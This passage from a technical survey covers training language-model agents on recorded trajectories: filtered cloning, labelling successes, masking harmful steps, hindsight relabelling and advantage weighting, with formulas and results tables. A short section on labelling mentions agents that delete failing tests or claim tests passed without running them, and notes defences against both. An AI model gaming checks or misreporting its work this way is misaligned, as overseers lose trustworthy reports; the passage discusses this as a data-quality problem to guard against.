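where $n$ is the number of trajectories and $C$ is a coverage coefficient like $C^*$. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, it needs on the order of $H^4 C/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, and no algorithm can improve on the power of $H$. For data with step rewards, the known lower limit is of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Hiding the step rewards thus costs an extra factor of $H$, or fifty times as many trajectories in a fifty-step task. Comparisons between pairs of trajectories can replace the numerical totals at the same leading rate, up to constants that depend on how people compare them.

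The picture changes when the outcome is a success only if every step succeeds. For this case, Ren and Xie prove that with $n$ trajectories any offline learner can fall short of the best policy by

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1 - n \cdot 2^{1-H}\right)$$

on average, even if the environment has no randomness and $C$ is at most 2. Getting the shortfall below 1/8 takes at least $2^{H-2}$ trajectories. That is 256 for ten steps, about 262,000 for twenty, and 280 trillion for fifty.

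A lock with $H$ two-way switches illustrates the problem. If the recordings set each switch at random, each switch is in its correct position in about half of them, so coverage of each step looks excellent. But only one attempt in $2^H$ opens the lock, or about one in a million with twenty switches. All other attempts end in the same failure, whether one switch was wrong or all of them.

Most agent tasks are easier than this lock. Competent demonstrators get each step right far more than half of the time. If they do so 98% of the time, 67% of twenty-step attempts succeed, and copying the successful ones already produces a good agent. Steps where a mistake can be corrected also don't count towards the exponent, so a software agent that can undo a bad edit has only a few steps that must be right the first time. The barrier matters most when recordings contain almost no successes and many decisions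 are irreversible, which is also when people would most like to learn from failures.

Ren and Xie state formally what makes an outcome informative enough. Let $r$ and $r'$ be two candidate explanations of the data, each assigning a reward to every step, and let $R(\tau; r)$ be the outcome that $r$ implies for trajectory $\tau$. They define

$$\kappa = \sup_{r \neq r'} \frac{\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(r_h - r'_h)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(R(\tau;r) - R(\tau;r'))^2\big]}.$$

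A large $\kappa$ means that two very different accounts of which steps were good predict nearly the same outcomes, so it is impossible to tell from the data which is right. A second coefficient, $\chi$, measures the same ambiguity for the targets used in value learning, and equals 1 when the outcome is a plain sum. If both coefficients are moderate, the number of trajectories needed grows only polynomially with the horizon.

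This requires several further conditions. The learner must know the rule that combines steps into an outcome, and the value of the remaining steps must enter that rule linearly and without magnification. The data must cover the best policy, and the models of rewards and values must be rich enough to represent the true ones. A developer can check few of these conditions for a language-model agent, but can often change the data. Recording a reward at every step removes the need for $\kappa$. In the lock example, a single attempt would be enough to open the lock if the data recorded which switches were right.

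## Labelling trajectories and choosing which steps to copy

The simplest way to use recorded rewards is to filter trajectories. A developer labels each trajectory a success or a failure, discards the failures and trains the agent to imitate the rest. This method, called filtered behavioural cloning or rejection-sampling fine-tuning, needs no critic, but it depends on accurate labels and discards every good step in a failed trajectory. Several methods from 2026 recover some of those steps.

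### Where success labels come from

For software tasks, the label usually comes from tests. On SWE-bench, an agent solves a task if the tests that used to fail now pass and no other test has broken. Tests check only the behaviour they were written to cover, so a patch can pass and still introduce a bug. They also limit where data can come from, because many codebases have few tests.

Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, replaced the tests with a rule that works on any codebase. A teacher model first changes the code in response to a vague prompt about a randomly chosen function, which produces a patch $P_1$. The teacher then writes a description of the change, and in a second run it tries to reproduce the change from the description, which produces $P_2$. The label is the share of the first patch's lines that the second patch contains:

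$$r = \frac{|P_2 \cap P_1|}{|P_1|}.$$

This rule can score a correct patch low because it solves the problem with different lines, and it gives a score of 1 to a patch that contains every original line plus a new bug. Shen and colleagues found that line overlap correlated very strongly with the share of issues solved across 1,036 evaluations on SWE-bench Verified. However, each evaluation averages over many tasks, so the correlation shows that the rule ranks models well but not how often it mislabels a single trajectory.

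Where there is neither a test nor a reference answer, a language model can judge the trajectory. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) prompts the judge to read the complete trajectory and decide whether to keep it, citing evidence. The agent's reasoning and plans do not count as evidence of what it did. Without this rule, the judge could accept a trajectory in which the agent wrote that all tests passed but never ran them. The judge cannot see the task's private tests, so it can miss errors that leave no trace in the terminal output.

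### Successes that nobody wants copied

Filtering by accurate labels can still keep trajectories that passed by unwanted means. Some of these means are easy to block. For example, an agent gains nothing by deleting a failing test if graders keep the tests hidden and restore the original test files before running them. Careless work that happens to succeed is harder to detect.

Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, studied 1,136 passing trajectories from eight models on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each trajectory, they merged other passing solutions to the same task into a graph of known routes. They labelled every step as exploration, editing, verification or bookkeeping, then scored how well the trajectory matched the graph and whether its stages came in a sensible order. The lowest tier, called Lucky Passes, made up 10.7% of the trajectories. In these, agents repeatedly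 broke and repaired the code, retried failed actions blindly or never checked their fix. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model, so the choice of teacher affects how much of this behaviour remains after filtering by tests.

The 10.7% figure depends on the cutoff. Sahoo and colleagues chose the one that best separated passing from failing trajectories on a related score in a pilot. A sound but unusual solution can also score low, because the graph contains only routes that other agents took.

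*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) tests whether filtering trajectories by behaviour improves agents that fine-tune other language models. In a sample of 100 early trajectories, 22 used too little training data, 22 relied mostly on synthetic data, and 23 produced a model that did not end its answers properly. An agent trained on trajectories filtered only for behaviour scored 30.66 overall, compared with 26.13 for one trained on trajectories filtered only for outcome. Outcome filtering improved results in eight of the twelve test settings and behaviour filtering in seven, but the outcome-filtered agent never completed a successful training run in two settings.

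### Filtered cloning as one step of improvement

In the earlier example of a failing test, the agent can edit the suspicious function (A), rerun the test to read the error (B) or reinstall the packages (C). Of 100 recordings, 55 succeed. Actions that succeed more often than average make up a larger share of the 55 successes than of the 100 recordings.

| Action | Share of all recordings | Chance of success | Successes per 100 recordings | Share of the successes |
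|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.545 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.8 | 24 | 0.436 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.018 |

A clone of the successes chooses the actions in the proportions of the last column. It succeeds $0.545 \times 0.5 + 0.436 \times 0.8 + 0.018 \times 0.1 \approx 62.4\%$ of the time, compared with 55% for a clone of everything and 80% for an agent that always chooses B. In general, by Bayes' rule, the filtered clone follows

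$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)},$$

where $Q$ and $V$ are the success rates of the behaviour policy. Actions with a positive advantage become more common and the others rarer, although nobody has estimated an advantage.

Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that the relative gain from one such decision equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by their squared mean. In the example, the variance of $Q$ is 0.0405 and the squared mean is 0.3025, so the ratio is 0.134 and the success rate rises by 13.4%, from 55% to 62.4%. When a task involves several decisions, the relative gain from any situation is at least this ratio, calculated for the decision made there.

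Russo also proves that filtered cloning is a cautious form of policy improvement. Among policies within a certain distance of the behaviour policy, it has the largest first-order gain, meaning the gain from better actions in the situations that the behaviour policy visits. The distance is the $\chi^2$ divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) = \sum_a \frac{(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_\beta(a \mid s))^2}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)},$$

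which grows quickly when a policy shifts probability to an action that was rare in the recordings. Nobody has to choose the limit, because the data determine it. In the example it is again 0.134.

This is a single step of improvement because the success rates in the formula are the old policy's. Filtering the same recordings again changes nothing. If the improved agent made new recordings, filtering those would raise its success rate to 67%, and further rounds of recording and filtering would bring it towards 80%.

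In its exact form, filtering cannot lower the success rate, and it never gives probability to an action that nobody tried. However, it may barely improve the success rate. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the demonstrators choose each equally often. Filtering raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. A developer can detect such a small improvement without running the agent by measuring how far the trained policy has moved from the behaviour policy on the successful trajectories. This measurement requires the behaviour policy's probabilities, which are unavailable for human logs. The guarantee that filtering won't lower the success rate also assumes a perfect fit, so it does not cover a small student model that cannot reproduce its teacher's successes.

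Filtered cloning is also linked directly to the expected return $J(\pi)$. With rewards of 0 or 1, one can reweight the recorded trajectories to obtain the success rate of a new policy and apply the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$ to the weights:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\beta}\!\left[\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_\beta(\tau)}\,R(\tau)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\beta}\big[R(\tau)\log \pi(\tau)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

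*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows that the right-hand side of the bound is the filtered cloning objective. The two sides are equal when the new policy matches the old one, and the bound loosens as the two policies diverge. A drop in training loss is therefore weaker evidence of a better agent late in training than early on.

The objective has an upper bound because a log-probability cannot exceed zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives this as the reason that filtered methods are stable. These methods include STaR (2022) and ReST (2023), which trained language models on their own filtered outputs. Lowering the log-probability of failures has no such limit.

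Accepting failures by mistake does more harm than rejecting successes. If a checker rejects 20% of the successes at random, the developer only loses data, because the proportions in the table stay the same. Accepting 20% of the failures lowers the clone's success rate from 62.4% to 60.1%, which removes nearly a third of the gain. With plenty of data, a strict checker is better than a lenient one, unless it systematically rejects a good approach, as the line-overlap rule might.

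When rewards can fall between 0 and 1, like the 0.8 for the hoodie, success has to be defined. Keeping each trajectory with a probability equal to its reward preserves Russo's guarantee. A common alternative is to keep only trajectories whose reward exceeds a threshold, which can make the policy improve faster or make it worse. Russo simulates a choice among 100 options, one that reliably earns about 0.9 and 99 whose rewards average 0.5 but vary widely. With a moderately high threshold, the policy learns to choose the reliable option. With a very high one, it learns to choose options that occasionally earn almost 1, and ends up worse than the original policy.

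### What filtering costs

The first drawback of filtering is that it discards data. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) notes that filtering removes about 61% of the roughly 25,000 software trajectories in SWE-smith.

Keeping only successful trajectories mostly discards attempts at hard tasks. Suppose an agent attempts an easy task and a hard one 100 times each, and succeeds 90 times on the easy task and 10 times on the hard one. Nine out of ten retained trajectories then show the easy task. Capping the number of successes kept per task would even this out, but it doesn't help with tasks the agent never solves. *FailForge* (Lv, E and colleagues, 2026) ran a strong model, Kimi-K2.6, five times on each of 2,401 software tasks. The model failed all five times on 832 of them, so filtering removed more than a third of the tasks.

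The filter also favours trajectories that succeeded partly by luck, which a clone can't reproduce by copying the actions. If a website times out in half of all sessions and most of those sessions fail, the retained trajectories contain few timeouts and so give the clone few examples of how to handle them. Russo's bound on the effect of an imperfect fit includes a factor for this mismatch between the retained trajectories and the environment's usual behaviour. The factor is 1 when the environment is deterministic, which is true of writing a single answer but not of most agent tasks.

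Experiments have given mixed results on whether filtering is worth these drawbacks. In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), agents that carry out machine-learning research did best when they learned only from runs that beat a baseline implementation. Agents trained on unfiltered data, or on data filtered by standardised scores, did worse.

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports no clear gain in accuracy from discarding failed demonstrations. In its method, a small student model starts each task, a teacher takes over at a random step, and the student trains on the teacher's continuation. Discarding the continuations that failed changed accuracy by −0.25 points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, and by +1.21 points on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Both confidence intervals include zero. The filtering reduced the training text by 32.5% on HotpotQA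 and 10.8% on ALFWorld.

Shen and colleagues compared four overlap thresholds between 0 and 1, with up to 7,400 trajectories each, and found no significant difference (p = 0.066). They used three random seeds per condition, which they estimate is too few to reliably detect differences below two or three points, so this is weak evidence that the thresholds are equally good. But Raoof and colleagues' best agent also learned from trajectories selected by length rather than outcome.

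The results may vary because, under Russo's formula, filtering helps to the extent that the recorded choices affected success. The ALFWorld teacher succeeded on 92.7% of the training tasks working alone, so copying only its successes could add little. If a teacher fails mainly because some tasks are too hard for it, dropping the failures removes those tasks without showing which actions are better.

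### Masking harmful steps

Filtering whole trajectories by success keeps every step of a successful attempt, even those not worth copying. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* tested a variant in which the teacher took over only attempts that the student had failed, and the training set kept the continuations that succeeded. On HotpotQA, dropping everything after the teacher's third step removed 1.6% of the text and raised accuracy by 0.34 points. In long continuations, the teacher probably struggled before it succeeded, which makes the last steps poor examples.

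Developers also shorten trajectories because many exceed the length a model can process. *ML-AutoResearch* got better results from training on only complete trajectories than on a larger set that included shortened ones. Shen and colleagues found that the results depended on how much was cut. Training on 3,000 trajectories that had lost only a small part of their steps gave 43.0% on SWE-bench Verified, against 40.6% for complete ones and 37.5% for a random selection of shortened ones. Removing the teacher's reasoning and keeping only the tool calls lowered the score far more, from 41.0% to 23.0% for a model trained on 4,200 trajectories.

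Slinko and colleagues select individual steps from failed trajectories. They sampled 5,000 resolved and 5,000 unresolved trajectories from SWE-smith to train Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They asked a critic model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to imagine the shortest correct path to a fix and mark each step as good, unnecessary or harmful, without telling it whether the trajectory had succeeded. Labelling 5,000 trajectories cost $660, or about 13 cents each.

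The loss for a trajectory gives every step a weight $w_t$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The weight is 0 for a harmful step in a failed trajectory and 1 for every other step. Harmful steps stay in the context, as observations do, because later steps may correct them. Suppose that in a failed trajectory the teacher edits the wrong file, sees a test fail and undoes the edit. The student learns to undo such an edit when it finds one in its history, but it does not learn to make one.

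| Training data | Solved on SWE-bench Verified (%) | Solved at least once in seven tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.0 | – |
| 5,000 failures | 28.5 | 42.3 |
| 5,000 failures, harmful steps masked | 29.7 | 43.2 |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures | 28.5 | 43.8 |
| 5,000 successes | 30.9 | 45.8 |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures, harmful steps in the failures masked | 32.2 | 45.8 |
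| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures, harmful steps in both masked | 29.4 | 41.2 |

Adding unmasked failures to the successes lowered the score by 2.4 points, while adding masked failures raised it by 1.3 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). But two models trained with different seeds differed by 1.1 points on average. The evidence for masking is firmer when the model trains only on failures. Slinko and colleagues pooled five training runs in that setting and found that masking added 1.1 points. With seven tries per task, step masking had no advantage over filtered cloning.

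The comparison also doesn't control for the number of trajectories. Step masking used 10,000 and filtered cloning used 5,000, although SWE-smith contains nearly 10,000 successes. Another 5,000 successes might have helped at least as much as the 5,000 masked failures. Masking is most useful when there are no more successes to add.

The critic was not very accurate. Slinko and colleagues compared its labels with their own on 444 steps from 20 trajectories. They agreed with 60% of its harmful labels, but it found only 28% of the steps they labelled harmful. It marked 7.1% of the steps in the 5,000 failures as harmful. If its error rates were the same there, about 15% of all steps were harmful, and the student still copied more than two thirds of those harmful steps. A better critic could therefore increase the gain.

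The critic's false alarms may explain why masking steps in successful trajectories lowered the score. Successful trajectories contain fewer real mistakes, so more of the marked steps are likely to be useful, such as exploration that a shortest path would omit. Still, a drop of 2.8 points is surprising when the critic marked only 4.1% of the steps in these trajectories. Differences between training runs could account for part of the drop.

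### Why copying failures helps

The largest jump in the table, from 7.0% to about 28%, came from training on trajectories that had all failed. Most of their steps were sound. Slinko and colleagues examined 20 trajectories by hand and judged at most 24% of the steps in the unresolved ones to be mistakes. An agent can find the right file, reproduce the bug and run the tests correctly, then fail because it mishandled one special case. Shen and colleagues suggest that incorrect trajectories teach skills such as navigating a codebase and turning an intention into an edit.

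The failures also came from a teacher model much stronger than the student. An action that is worse than the teacher's average can still be better than what the student would have done, in which case copying it helps the student.

This benefit should shrink as base models improve. The base model in the experiment dates from 2024 and could barely operate as a software agent. Lv and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-4B, which has an eighth as many parameters but already solved 54.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Filtered cloning raised this only to 59.6%. A model that can already use the tools has less to learn from failed trajectories, but copying the mistakes in them is just as harmful. Shen and colleagues expect that checking trajectories may become necessary once a model has learned the skills that unchecked ones teach.

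### Giving a failed trajectory a new instruction

A failed trajectory may be a good demonstration of a different task. The WebShop agent that was looking for a red women's top and chose a black men's polo shirt would have succeeded if it had been asked for the polo shirt. Changing the instruction to match the result is called hindsight relabelling, after hindsight experience replay, a method developed for robots in 2017.

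*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) relabels failed runs by language-model agents in four stages. A detector first classifies each failure and discards runs with serious errors, such as invented observations. An extractor then lists what the agent achieved, using only facts from the observations. Next, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction that the trajectory fulfils, and Qwen2.5-72B checks it independently. If either model's confidence is too low, GPT-4o-mini can try again, with a limit of three attempts in total. The last stage turns the accepted pairs into training data for cloning and for a preference method, which trains the model to rate the trajectory as a better fit for the new instruction than for the old one.

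Ding collected 3,000 failures and 500 successes from GPT-3.5-turbo on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, and tested on 200 other WebArena tasks. The pipeline accepted 71.5% of the failures and cost $2.98 to run.

| Training data (% of tasks solved) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 20.9 | 13.7 |
| 3,000 failures, original instructions | 13.9 | 25.6 | 18.0 |
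| 500 successes | 17.8 | 29.9 | 22.3 |
| Successes and relabelled failures | 26.5 | 37.7 | 29.9 |

As with the software agents, copying failures unchanged beat no training. Relabelling them helped much more, although not all of the gain came from better instructions. When Ding attached random instructions to the failures, the 7-billion-parameter model still reached 20.4%, more than with successes alone. Without the preference training, the model reached 24.0%.

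Ding removed parts of the pipeline one at a time and found that the confidence check mattered most. Without it, 15.0% of the new instructions were wrong and the score fell to 22.3%. Adding the second judge cut the share of wrong instructions from 5.9% to 2.9%. Relabelling helped most with attempts that were unfinished or broke one of the user's conditions, while tool crashes left little to relabel.

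*Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends relabelling to successful trajectories, which often achieve other goals along the way. In its method, Hindsight Supervised Learning, a larger model, with 70 billion parameters, lists every goal the agent reached. Each goal becomes a demonstration that ends at the step where the agent reached it. The larger model also marks steps irrelevant to the new goal, which are excluded from the training loss. For the black polo shirt, the search for a women's top would be such a step.

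Easy goals turn up by accident more often than hard ones. To offset this, the method samples a demonstration of $T$ steps, $n$ of them relevant, with a weight of

$$w = \left(\frac{n}{T}\right)^{0.8} n.$$

A ten-step demonstration with six relevant steps counts about twice as much as a two-step demonstration with two relevant steps. The correction is only partial. In ALFWorld, tasks that involve examining an object made up less than 5% of the relabelled data, and an agent trained with 800 ordinary demonstrations plus relabelling solved only 55% of those tasks.

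Relabelling raised the success rate of a 1-billion-parameter agent in unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms from 78.4% to 97.8%, even though a manual check of 200 new labels found 10% of them wrong. In WebShop, where a trajectory can achieve only one goal, the average score rose from 63.8 to 67.0. Relabelling just the final goal of failed ALFWorld attempts gave a success rate of 70.2%, worse than no relabelling. With only 800 ordinary demonstrations, the full method reached 83.6%, but this fell to 58.2% when the loss included irrelevant steps.

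These results do not carry over directly to a fixed dataset, because the method collects 18 new trajectories from the current agent at every training step. Li and colleagues also tested BAGEL (2024), which labels and filters agent trajectories once, before training. It reached 91.8% in the unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms but scored 62.2 in WebShop, slightly below training on ordinary demonstrations alone. Relabelling old recordings is therefore most promising where one attempt can achieve many things, and less promising for software fixes, because a failed fix rarely achieves anything a user would have asked for.

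### Turning persistent failures into successes

For the 832 tasks that Kimi-K2.6 failed five times, Lv and colleagues kept the original goal and had the model try again with advice. Kimi-K2.6 first read its failed trajectories, the test results and the correct patch. It then wrote a short guide, which they call a skill, covering when the advice applies, which principles a correct fix must follow, what mistakes to avoid and how to investigate. One principle is to check every place that uses a renamed identifier, not only the one that raised the error.

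A second model, GPT-5.4, rejected any guide that would let a reader reconstruct the patch. Kimi-K2.6 then made five new attempts at each task with the guide in its context. The first successful attempt at a task went into the training data with the guide removed, so the student had to learn the behaviour without the advice.

Lv and colleagues compared this with five more attempts without help and five attempts with a hint about the specific bug. The student model was Qwen3.5-4B.

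| Extra attempts on the 832 failed tasks | Tasks recovered | Student's score on SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (filtered cloning) | – | 59.6 |
| Five without help | 119 | 63.0 |
| Five with a specific hint | 352 | 63.8 |
| Five with a general guide | 218 | 66.2 |

Hints recovered the most tasks, but guides produced the better student. A teacher that knows where the bug is can skip the investigation, and a student that copies it without having the hint learns to act before finding the cause. A teacher with a general guide still has to investigate, so the trajectory includes those steps. Two further tests fit this explanation. Without the check for leaked solutions, the student scored 63.6%, about the same as with hints. When Lv and colleagues gave the teacher a guide written for another task in the same codebase, it still recovered 59% as many tasks as with the matching guide,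 compared with 21% for hints.

The recovered trajectories were also more useful per example than the original ones. Replacing some of the original successes with an equal number of recovered ones raised the score from 59.6% to 63.8%. This supports the concern that filtering favours easy tasks, since the student gained from harder examples even though the total number of examples stayed the same.

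The guides' advantage over extra unaided attempts was smaller elsewhere. With Qwen3.5-9B it was only 0.8 points (67.2% against 66.4%), and on a benchmark with several programming languages the two approaches tied on the first attempt for both students. Unaided attempts are also simpler because they don't need a correct patch or a check for leaks. Both approaches require a working copy of the environment, so a developer who has only a log of past customer conversations can't use either.

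## Weighting copied steps by their outcome

Filtering gives every recorded step a weight of 1 or 0 in the copying loss. Graded weights can make better use of the same records by giving a large weight to a step that turned out much better than usual and almost none to a poor one. The training code barely changes, because it still raises the probability of recorded actions. The only addition is an estimate of each step's advantage.

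### The exponential weight

The usual formula for the weight comes from the constrained problem introduced earlier, in which the learner wants a high expected advantage but has to stay close to the behaviour policy. For a single situation $s$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) \le \epsilon.$$

To solve it, put a price $\lambda$ on each unit of divergence and add a multiplier $\nu$ for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(a \mid s)$ to zero gives

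$$A(s,a) - \lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} + 1\right) - \nu = 0.$$

The logarithm therefore equals $A(s,a)/\lambda$ plus a number that is the same for every action, and the solution is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The price $\lambda$ is the temperature. An action that nobody recorded has $\pi_\beta = 0$ and keeps a probability of zero, so the learner never has to guess its value.

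In the failing-test example, the advantages are −0.05 for editing right away (A), +0.25 for rerunning the test (B) and −0.45 for reinstalling the packages (C). At a temperature of 0.25, the weights are 0.82, 2.72 and 0.17, and the success rate rises from 55% to 68%.

| Temperature | A | B | C | Success rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 55% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 59% | 0.02 |
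| 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 68% | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 77% | 0.84 |
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 1.20 |

At an infinite temperature, all weights are equal and the method is plain copying. As the temperature falls to zero, all the probability moves to the recorded action with the highest estimated advantage, which is ideal if the estimates are right. Suppose the data also contain a single record of a fourth action, D, that happened to succeed. The new policy chooses D about 4% of the time at a temperature of 0.25, and about 64% of the time at 0.05. A high temperature is a crude form of pessimism because it limits how much a lucky record like this can change the policy.

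A language model cannot store a table of probabilities for every situation, so training has to find parameters that bring the model close to $\pi^*$. Minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ over the recorded situations amounts to maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right],$$

apart from the factor $1/Z(s)$, which affects only how much each situation counts. The behaviour policy has disappeared from the formula, because drawing actions from the dataset already supplies it. The method therefore works on human logs, where nobody knows the probabilities behind the choices.

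In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) developed this method for simulated robots and animated characters. They cap the weights because occasional huge weights can make the gradients explode. They also average over the situations in the data instead of those the new policy would reach, an approximation that holds only while the new policy stays close to the one that produced the data. The paper that introduced implicit language Q-learning, which estimates a value for each token, found the weighting sensitive to tuning on language models.

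Reward-weighted regression, an older method from 2007, uses the return in the exponent instead of the advantage. Subtracting $V(s)$ rescales all the weights within one situation equally, so the choice only affects how much weight different situations get relative to each other. The agent in the earlier example succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts at an easy task and 10 of 100 at a hard one. Filtering leaves nine easy successes for each hard one. With advantages and a temperature of 0.25, an easy success has a weight of 1.5 and a hard one 37, so the ten hard successes get 65% of the total weight and the ninety easy ones 24%. Most of the rest goes to failures on the hard task, because their returns were only slightly below the average for that task.

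The 68% in the table holds only if the weights use each action's true advantage, averaged over everything that might happen next. A single trajectory shows only how one attempt ended. If every success in the example gets a weight of $\exp(0.45/0.25) \approx 6.0$ and every failure $\exp(-0.55/0.25) \approx 0.11$, the trained policy succeeds 62.1% of the time, slightly less than the filtered clone's 62.4%. Lowering the temperature only removes the remaining weight on failures, so the result approaches filtered cloning and never gets near 80%. Doing better requires an advantage estimate that averages out luck. Peng and colleagues blend the recorded return with a value network's predictions for later steps, and report somewhat worse results with raw returns.

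### Advantages from repeated attempts

A value network takes memory and can itself be wrong. When the data contain several attempts at the same task, their average reward can replace it. The leave-one-out estimate compares attempt $i$ with the other $n-1$ attempts:

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

A variant taken from the online algorithm GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of four attempts succeeds, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the leave-one-out advantages are 1 for the success and −1/3 for each failure. The GRPO advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, and exponentiating them gives weights of 5.6 and 0.56.

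If a task has only one attempt, the leave-one-out average has no terms and the GRPO formula divides zero by zero. A developer could subtract the average over all tasks instead, but then any success on an easy task would count as good work and any failure on a hard task as bad work. Customer-service logs have only one attempt per task because each customer's request occurs once.

Several attempts don't help either if they all end the same way. In *NAT*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-3.5 three times on each question of three datasets. On HotpotQA, the first round solved 41% of the questions, the second added 8% and the third 4%. They estimate that even unlimited attempts would solve no more than 60%, leaving only failed attempts to compare on the rest.

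The estimate is also weak for agents because the group average approximates $V$ only at the start of the task. Every step in a trajectory therefore receives the same advantage, whether it helped or not. Estimating the advantage of the tenth step this way would require several attempts that continue from the same ninth step, but recordings of separate attempts almost never include these.

### Recorded programs as training data

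Writing a whole program as a single action avoids this weakness, since tests determine its value. In *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026) used this setting to try three ways of weighting without a value network. They took Python solutions from CodeNet, a collection of about 4,000 programming problems with 14 million solutions submitted by people, and kept at most 50 correct ones per problem.

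A solution earned a reward of 1 for passing all tests, −0.1 for failing some, −0.5 for running out of time, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. Training used groups of four solutions to the same problem, with at least one correct and one incorrect in each group. Requiring both makes the advantages less noisy, but it excludes every problem without a correct solution. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and each run was limited to one graphics processor and 30 hours.

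The table gives single-attempt success on APPS+, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty.

| Training (% solved) | 7B, introductory | 7B, interview | 7B, competition | 0.5B, introductory | 0.5B, interview | 0.5B, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.50 | 7.01 | 1.42 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.21 | 11.30 | 1.38 | 1.94 | 1.87 | 0.16 |
| Leave-one-out advantage | 6.98 | 10.31 | 2.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
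| GRPO advantage | 7.72 | 12.14 | 2.67 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Exponential of GRPO advantage | 7.14 | 11.09 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 2.15 | 0.10 |

For the larger model, using the rewards helped more on harder problems. Copying did best on introductory problems, and the GRPO advantage was slightly ahead on interview problems. On competition problems, copying brought no gain, while the GRPO advantage nearly doubled the base model's score. With ten tries per problem, copying lowered the competition score from 8.2% to 6.3%, and the GRPO advantage raised it to 11.5%. These are small differences between low scores, reported without margins of error.

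The smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, needed the exponential weights. Wu, Anand and colleagues suggest that small models need rewards on a different scale. Another possible explanation is that exponential weights are always positive. Raw advantages add up to zero within each group, so training discourages some programs as strongly as it encourages others, and the model gets little general practice at imitating human solutions. Exponential weights give it that practice, which may be all that the smaller model could use, since plain copying did about as well.

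On MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, none of the methods improved the larger model, which already solved 64.4%. The smaller model rose from 36.2% to 39.4% with the GRPO advantage and fell to 35.0% with the exponential weights. So the exponential weights never gave the best result for the larger model, and the clearest gains over copying came from an objective that also lowers the probability of failures. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* gives a reason to expect this. It finds that a policy trained without negative examples stays closer to the one that produced the data, which limits how far it can improve before it needs new samples.

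### Reusing the successes with importance weights

Another kind of weight does not use advantages. Filtered cloning maximises a lower bound on the expected return, and *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) starts from this bound. Maximising the bound instead of the return itself loses little at first. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) shows that when the trajectories come from the model itself, filtered cloning follows the same gradient, up to a constant factor, as REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with rewards of 0 and 1.

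To keep the bound tight as the policy changes, Qin and Springenberg insert an auxiliary policy $q$ and apply the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$ to the ratio $\pi/q$ instead of $\pi/\pi_\beta$:

$$J(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\beta}\left[\frac{q(\tau)}{\pi_\beta(\tau)}\,R(\tau)\log\pi(\tau)\right] + \text{constant}.$$

Setting $q = \pi_\beta$ gives ordinary filtered cloning. When $q$ is the current policy, the bound equals the expected return and has the same gradient. Importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) uses a slightly older copy of the model as $q$.

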